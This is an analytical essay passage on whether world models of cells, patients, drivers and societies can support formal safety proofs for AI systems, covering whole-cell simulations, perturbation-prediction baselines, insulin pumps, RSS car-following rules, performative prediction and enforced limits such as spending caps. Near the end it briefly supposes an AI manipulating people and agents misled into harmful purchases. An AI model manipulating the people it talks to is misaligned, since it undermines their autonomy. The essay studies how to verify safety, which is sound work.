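The glucose model works with a few dozen quantities, whereas a whole-cell model is meant to include everything a cell does. Jonathan Karr and colleagues published the first whole-cell model in 2012, for *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. They combined 28 smaller models of processes such as copying DNA and making proteins. According to *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models*, their 128 simulated cells matched real ones in doubling time, chemical composition and gene activity.

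Later work has concentrated on JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that biologists stripped down to 493 genes. In 2022, a group at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of its life in three dimensions. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues simulated the whole cell cycle, including growth, chromosome replication and division, in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (2026). The model tracks molecules rather than atoms, but simulating a 105-minute cycle still takes six days (*A bacterial cell, simulated molecule by molecule, lives its full life cycle*, 2026), about 80 times as long as the cell takes.

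In 50 repeat runs, the model's average doubling time came within about two minutes of the measured one. This is impressive, but it is a weaker test than it sounds. ScienceBlog reports that the team's partners produced new images and DNA measurements both to test the model and to refine it, so some of the agreement comes from fitting. Doubling time also reflects the combined effect of thousands of reactions, so errors in some can cancel errors in others. A safety claim would more often be about what happens when something new enters the cell, and matching an undisturbed cycle is little evidence that the model can predict that.

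### Neural networks against addition

AI researchers hope to learn a "virtual cell" from data without modelling its mechanisms. They train large networks on gene activity in millions of cells, then use them to predict how that activity would change if a gene were switched on or off. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven such networks. In one data set, biologists had raised the activity of 100 genes individually and of 124 pairs of genes. The networks trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half.

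The competitor was addition. If $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the activity levels (on a logarithmic scale) after raising gene A or gene B, and $y^{\varnothing}$ is the level in untreated cells, the prediction for the pair is

$$\hat y = y^A + y^B - y^{\varnothing}.$$

Every network had a larger error than this formula. The formula can't predict interactions, which are pairs of genes whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, but the networks were no better at finding them than a rule that always predicts no change. The networks rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and were seldom right when they did. No network consistently beat the average of the training data at predicting the effects of single genes absent from training.

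The data came from cancer cell lines, which may not be typical, but other groups have found much the same. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), from the drug company Pfizer, also reports a simple baseline that beats the best networks. In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported a similar result for a related task on four data sets. An April 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, treats the question as less settled, because the large networks do better on the measures used in some recent benchmarks.

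The choice of error measure matters a great deal for safety. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' main score is the square root of the summed squared errors over 1,000 genes. A model that is off by 0.1 on every gene scores about 3.2, while a model that is perfect on 999 genes and off by 3 on the last scores 3.0. The second model has the better score, but it is more dangerous if that last gene governs whether the cell dies, because an error of 3 on a logarithmic scale is a huge factor.

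The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, holds an annual virtual-cell competition and named its latest winners in November 2026, according to *Scientists Are Pursuing the Dream of a 'Virtual Cell'* (Greenwood, 2026).

### Why biology resists

Nobody has measured most of the parameters. An engineer can test a tyre on a rig, but the rate at which a patient's liver responds to insulin has to be inferred from blood samples, and several sets of parameter values may fit the same samples. Even the function of a part can be unknown. The minimal cell was designed to contain as little as possible, yet in 2019 *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* listed 91 of its 452 protein-coding genes as having unclear functions.

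People also differ from one another far more than carts do. The virtual adults of 2008 need between 21 and 98 units of insulin a day, but a hundred of them can't represent everyone. If one real patient in 1,000 has some unusual response, there is a 90% chance that none of the hundred has it. For the 2013 version, Dalla Man and colleagues also discarded randomly drawn patients whose parameters lay too far from the average, with a cut-off at the 95th percentile. Removing implausible patients is sensible in a simulator, but a safety proof has to cover the unusual patients who really exist. Formal verification could cover a continuous range of parameters instead of 300 virtual patients, but a controller proved safe over a range wide enough for everybody might give hardly any insulin.

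A person's insulin sensitivity also changes during the day. Visentin sorted 20 patients by how it varied between breakfast, lunch and dinner, and needed seven patterns to describe them.

Organisms that reproduce can evolve until the model no longer describes them accurately. Suppose that one cell in a million carries a mutation that gives it 10% more offspring per generation. Its descendants will equal the rest in number after about 145 generations, or 11 days if the cells divide every 105 minutes. Selection can also act on synthetic cells. In 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota built SpudCell, a simple cell assembled from non-living chemicals. A faster-growing variant overtook the original within five generations, according to 刘 (2026) in *完全由非生命化学成分组成， 拥有完整生命周期的合成细胞创建*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. By then, a proof about the original cell would have applied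 to only a minority of the population.

Finally, dangerous interactions are rare among a vast number of possible ones. In Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' data, two genes reinforced each other's effect in only 0.6% of the measurements. The experiment covered 124 pairs of genes, but humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form some 200 million pairs. Engineers can keep two pumps from interacting by putting them on separate circuits, but nobody can separate the parts of a patient's body that way.

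### What can be proved about a DNA synthesiser

These difficulties are central to a dispute about machines that make DNA to order. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that such a machine might come with a proof that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious bound. Critics of guaranteed safe AI think this is hopeless. They argue that knowing precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body, some 36 trillion cells, over years. When they wrote, the longest simulation covered 20 minutes of one minimal cell. A complete cycle of that cell has since been simulated, but this is still far short of what they say is needed.

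One reader objected that the critics had attacked the wrong claim. The reader said the proposal was to prove that a machine cannot make certain listed pathogens, which does not require simulating bodies. Both claims appear in the literature, and Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro put forward the narrower one in 2023. The critics' objection seems to hold for the broader claim but not for the narrower one.

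The narrow claim is provable because it is about text. To the machine's software, an order is a string of letters from a four-letter alphabet. Let $L$ be the list of forbidden sequences, and let a fixed rule decide whether an order $s$ matches an entry. The theorem is then

$$\text{for every } s: \quad \text{the software releases } s \;\Rightarrow\; s \text{ does not match } L.$$

The statement to be proved doesn't mention cells or patients, and programmers already prove statements of this kind. Extending the proof from the software to the physical machine requires assuming that the hardware makes only what the software releases, and that nobody has altered the software, the hardware or the list. These assumptions are hard to guarantee, and as the critics say, a buyer also needs an inspection to know that the machine on the bench is the one in the proof. But engineers and inspectors can work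 on these problems without having to predict the course of a disease.

The theorem doesn't show that the list and the matching rule capture what is dangerous. Biologists can list pathogens that have caused disease but not one that nobody has studied, and the proof doesn't help with those. A broader rule would catch more unknown relatives of known pathogens, but it would also block more legitimate research. The theorem also doesn't cover machines that lack the check, or what people later do with DNA that the check permits. It is still useful because it rules out the known dangers on every machine that has the check.

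### Claims that biology can support now

Insulin control succeeded under favourable conditions. The quantity that matters is blood glucose, a single number that a sensor measures every few minutes and that researchers have studied in many patients. One could defensibly claim that a given controller keeps glucose above 70 mg/dl after a meal in at least a stated share of cases, for adults like those in the trials and as long as the sensor and pump pass their checks. Nobody can yet make a comparable claim about a newly designed organism or a drug's lifetime effects, where there may be no single number to monitor and no way to undo the harm.

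Even for insulin, a monitor that watches only glucose can raise the alarm too late. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a pump that jams at its maximum rate of 150 units an hour. In a very sensitive virtual patient, glucose falls from 110 to 90 mg/dl in 27.5 minutes and reaches 70 ten minutes later. By the time an alarm set at 90 goes off, the pump has delivered about 69 units, nearly a day and a half's supply for the average virtual adult, and the insulin can't be removed.

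A limit on the pump's output would work much better. Programmers can prove that the software never commands more than a set number of units per hour, and a separate cut-off can stop a pump that exceeds that rate. Doctors have to supply the number from trials, and it may be wrong for a patient unlike those studied.

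## Can people and societies be modelled for a safety proof?

When a world model has to include human behaviour, modellers can try to predict what people will do, or they can set limits on that behaviour and prove safety for everything within those limits. Similarly, a hard limit on an insulin pump protects patients without anyone having to predict what their bodies will do.

### Predicting individual lives

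The best-known test of prediction is the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 1999. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes by age 15, such as school grades and eviction, using data from birth to age nine. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark regression on four variables chosen by an expert.

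The usual score for such predictions, $R^2$, is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average for everyone. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports best scores of around 0.2 for several of the outcomes. At that score, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from always guessing the average.

The six outcomes might have been unusually hard, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, tried to predict 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and the median gain over a regression on a single variable was 0.01. A few outcomes had an $R^2$ above 0.6, including height, which can be predicted almost as well from a child's sex and height at age nine alone. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and only about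 2,100 families, so newer methods or larger datasets may do better. But after interviewing 40 families from the study, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, suggest that the sources of unpredictability may apply broadly.

Averages over large groups are much easier to predict. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave AI models the plans of economics studies and compared their forecasts with results published later. The median error of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a guess based on the other papers' average result. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83% of them.

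This is good calibration, but about one result in five still falls outside the range. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. A benefit rule that leaves 99 families £10 better off and one family £990 worse off has an average effect of zero.

### Simulated people

Researchers also use language models to simulate particular people. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 1,052 American adults gave two-hour interviews and filled in surveys. In the version revised in November 2026, a language model given a person's interview and survey answers gave the same answer as that person to 72.8% of new survey questions. When participants answered again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the simulations reached about 92% of people's own consistency.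 Giving everybody the most common answer would have reached 75% on the same measure.

The simulations did worse at predicting behaviour. In games played for real money, they predicted people's choices no better than the group average did, partly because they behaved more like ideal profit-maximisers than real people do. In five psychology experiments, the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times too large, or 8.2 times if the model was given only each person's demographic details. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 469 effects, with predictions that correlated strongly with the real effects but were too large. Overestimating a harm is cautious, but overestimating a protection, such as people heeding a warning label, makes the world model unsafe.

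*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted the next choices of people it hadn't seen better than specialised models did. But a model can predict next choices well and still fail to simulate how people behave over time. Suppose a player pulls lever A for 50 rounds, notices that lever B now pays better, and pulls B for the next 50. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the last 99 choices correctly, but if it is used to simulate the player from the first choice onwards, it never switches to B.

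Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur by feeding its own choices back to it. In a task like the one above, some runs never switched levers. Binz and colleagues had run similar tests and found humanlike behaviour, and the two groups disagree about one task that both used. Such tests matter for safety proofs because a verifier also runs a world model on the model's own output, with no real person to correct it at each step.

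A new AI system may also put people in situations that no experiment has covered. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) found that predictors based on language models can make large errors under new conditions, sometimes reversing the true relationship, and that standard validation does not detect these errors.

### Setting limits on drivers

The alternative, which Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, is to treat human behaviour as nondeterministic within stated limits. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rules for self-driving cars mentioned earlier, is probably the best-developed example. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at the company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS requires a car to keep enough distance for the worst case, rather than trying to predict whether the driver ahead will brake.

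Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars. During its reaction time $\rho$, the rear car may still be accelerating at up to $a$. It then brakes at a rate of at least $b$, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most $B$. The safe distance is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B},$$

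or zero if this is negative. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of one second and $a = 2$ m/s². If $b = 4$ and $B = 8$, the rear car needs $30 + 1 + 128$ metres to stop and the front car needs 56, so the safe distance is about 103 metres. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Rear car brakes at no less than | Front car brakes at no more than | Safe distance |
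|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 103 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 114 m |
| 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 50 m |
| 4 m/s² | no limit: it hits a wall and stops dead | 159 m |

The proof therefore depends on its definition of reasonable behaviour. Many modern cars can brake at about 10 m/s² on a dry road, so a limit of 8 m/s² is an assumption about how hard drivers will brake, not how hard cars can. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the rear car has left only 103 metres, the rear car hits it at about 9.5 m/s. Raising the limit to 10 m/s² adds only 11 metres to the gap and removes the need to guess how hard drivers brake. The last row shows that even this limit can fail without any unreasonable driving, for example in a pile-up.

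Judging by traffic figures, ordinary drivers seem to break the more cautious version of the rule constantly. A busy motorway lane can carry about 2,000 cars an hour, or one every 1.8 seconds. At 30 m/s, this leaves an average gap of about 50 metres, less than half the 103 metres in the first row. If a self-driving car keeps 103 metres, other drivers will move into the gap, and the guarantee then lapses until the car restores its distance. A car that can reliably brake at 8 m/s² needs only about the gap that people already leave, but it can't rely on such braking in the rain.

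Legal limits are no safer as assumptions. To prove that a car can safely edge out from behind a parked van, we have to assume a top speed for traffic it can't see. The speed limit would often be too low. The European Transport Safety Council reported in 2019 that 35% to 75% of vehicles observed on urban roads were speeding, depending on the country.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes RSS as a system in which no collisions occur if everybody follows the rules. The aim for a single car on a real road is weaker. According to *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), the car should never *cause* an accident, though it may still be in one. When two cars meet head-on in one lane, the theorem verified in *Slow Down, Move Over* makes both responsible for avoiding a collision.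 If one driver keeps coming, the other can't prevent the crash by stopping. Allowing for every such driver would bring back the freezing robot problem, because no road would be safe to use.

### When people react to the policy

Societies are harder to model than traffic because people change their behaviour in response to the very policy that someone is trying to verify. The economist Robert Lucas made this criticism of economic models in 1976. Suppose that unemployment is

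$$5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

per cent, where $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expect. For years people have expected 2%, and whenever inflation happened to reach 4%, unemployment fell to 4%. A government that fits a line to these data will predict that permanent inflation of 6% will bring unemployment down to 3%. But once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%. The old data were accurate, but the pattern in them depended on the old policy. Lucas concluded that economists should model things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences.

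Machine learning has a version of this problem called performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues defined in 2020. A model with parameters $\theta$ produces data from a distribution $D(\theta)$, because people react to its predictions. The developers retrain it on the new data, people react again, and so on. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process settles down if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

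Here $\varepsilon$ bounds how far the data shift, in Wasserstein distance, for each unit of change in the model, $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the training loss, and $\beta$ bounds how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the distance shrinks to zero if this factor is below 1. If the factor is 1 or more, retraining may never converge.

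For example, suppose a navigation app forecasts a travel time of $f$ minutes on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is long. The actual time is $30 - c\,(f - 30)$ minutes, and each week the app forecasts the previous week's actual time. With the usual squared error, $\beta = \gamma$ and the condition is $c < 1$. If $c = 0.5$ and the first forecast is 20, the next forecasts are 35, 27.5 and 31.25, and they converge to 30. If $c = 1.5$ and the first forecast is 28, the next are 33, 25.5 and 36.75, and the swings keep growing.

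A model can be stable without being safe. If a bank expects a group of borrowers to default and charges them more interest, more of them may default because of the extra cost. The bank's forecast is then accurate and stable, but the borrowers are worse off.

Current simulations mostly leave out such feedback. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes a commercial platform that predicts how passengers will respond to the closure of a metro section. It predicts that 11.8% of affected riders will change their behaviour, compared with 9.3% under a conventional formula. Without that formula, the language model predicted 45%. The simulation doesn't yet include how the riders' changes alter crowding and travel times, which would affect later decisions. Imam has registered the forecast in advance so that it can be scored after the closure.

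A world model for a safety proof would have to include in its state what people know or believe about the system's policy, because those beliefs can affect what people do. The predictor in Newcomb's problem, which the infra-Bayesian agent faced earlier, is an extreme case. Epidemic forecasters also face this feedback when a forecast of a bad month keeps people at home.

Physical limits on behaviour are much more likely than predictions to stay correct after such reactions. If drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars, they may cut in more often, but they still can't brake much harder than their tyres allow. A limit based on past habits can become wrong when those habits change.

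### Manipulation and market crashes

A safety specification against manipulation would need a definition that distinguishes it from honest persuasion. One candidate defines manipulation as influence that a person would reject if they understood how it worked. To check this, a verifier would need a model of what the person would think if they understood the influence, and a simulation that matches 73% of survey answers is far from such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with harmful advice, because whether advice turns out to be harmful may depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

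If the model lets a person react in any way to any message, the only AI that provably never manipulates anyone is one that sends no messages. Developers could still prove narrower claims about the AI's output, for example that it sends each person at most one message a day. This would limit some methods of manipulation, but one message can be enough to manipulate someone.

Market instability is much easier to define. A specification might require that no share loses more than 10% of its value in five minutes. But prices depend on traders who watch one another, and no available model reliably bounds their combined behaviour. An exchange can instead enforce the limit by refusing trades outside a price band. Programmers can prove that the exchange's software never executes such a trade, whatever orders arrive.

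That proof does not cover how people respond. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in a main index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule, saying it had led investors to sell before trading stopped. The rule had worked as written, but it probably made the falls worse.

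### Can institutions make behaviour regular enough?

ARIA funds six teams to connect its Safeguarded AI programme with society. One, led by Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute, is meant to build a research field for better formal models of society. Another, led by Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, works on AI that follows the law. A third, at the University of Warwick, studies how to combine people's differing preferences about safety. ARIA's page on the teams lists no results. Members of the first two teams published position papers in 2025, *Full-Stack Alignment* and *Law-Following AI*. Both contain arguments and research agendas, but neither contains a model of society that a verifier could use.

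Some people conclude that safety proofs can't cover social effects. This seems right at present for open-ended effects, such as how millions of conversations with an AI change public opinion. Nobody can predict these effects well, and no physical limit comparable to a tyre's grip keeps them small.

Others point out that laws, contracts and protocols exist partly to make behaviour predictable. This is a good reason to be optimistic about modelling some parts of social life, but how much a proof can rely on a rule depends on how the rule is enforced. A speed limit makes speeding less common, so it can support an estimate of risk, but a proof can't treat speeding as impossible. A bank's software can refuse every payment above a customer's limit, so a proof can rely on that limit as long as the software is correct and nobody bypasses it.

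Even rules enforced by software depend on people. In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in the withdrawal code of The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about $60 million worth of digital currency. Most of the network's users then adopted a new version of Ethereum that returned the money, although the original rules had no procedure for doing so.

For many uses of AI, an enforced rule may still be enough. Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy spare parts for its warehouse carts from an account that can't spend more than £10,000 a day. Even if sellers lie to the agent or manipulate it, the company can lose at most £10,000 a day from that account, and proving this doesn't require a model of the sellers. But if thousands of companies run similar agents that all buy the same brake pads after a false rumour of a shortage, their purchases cause a real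 shortage even though every account stays within its limit.
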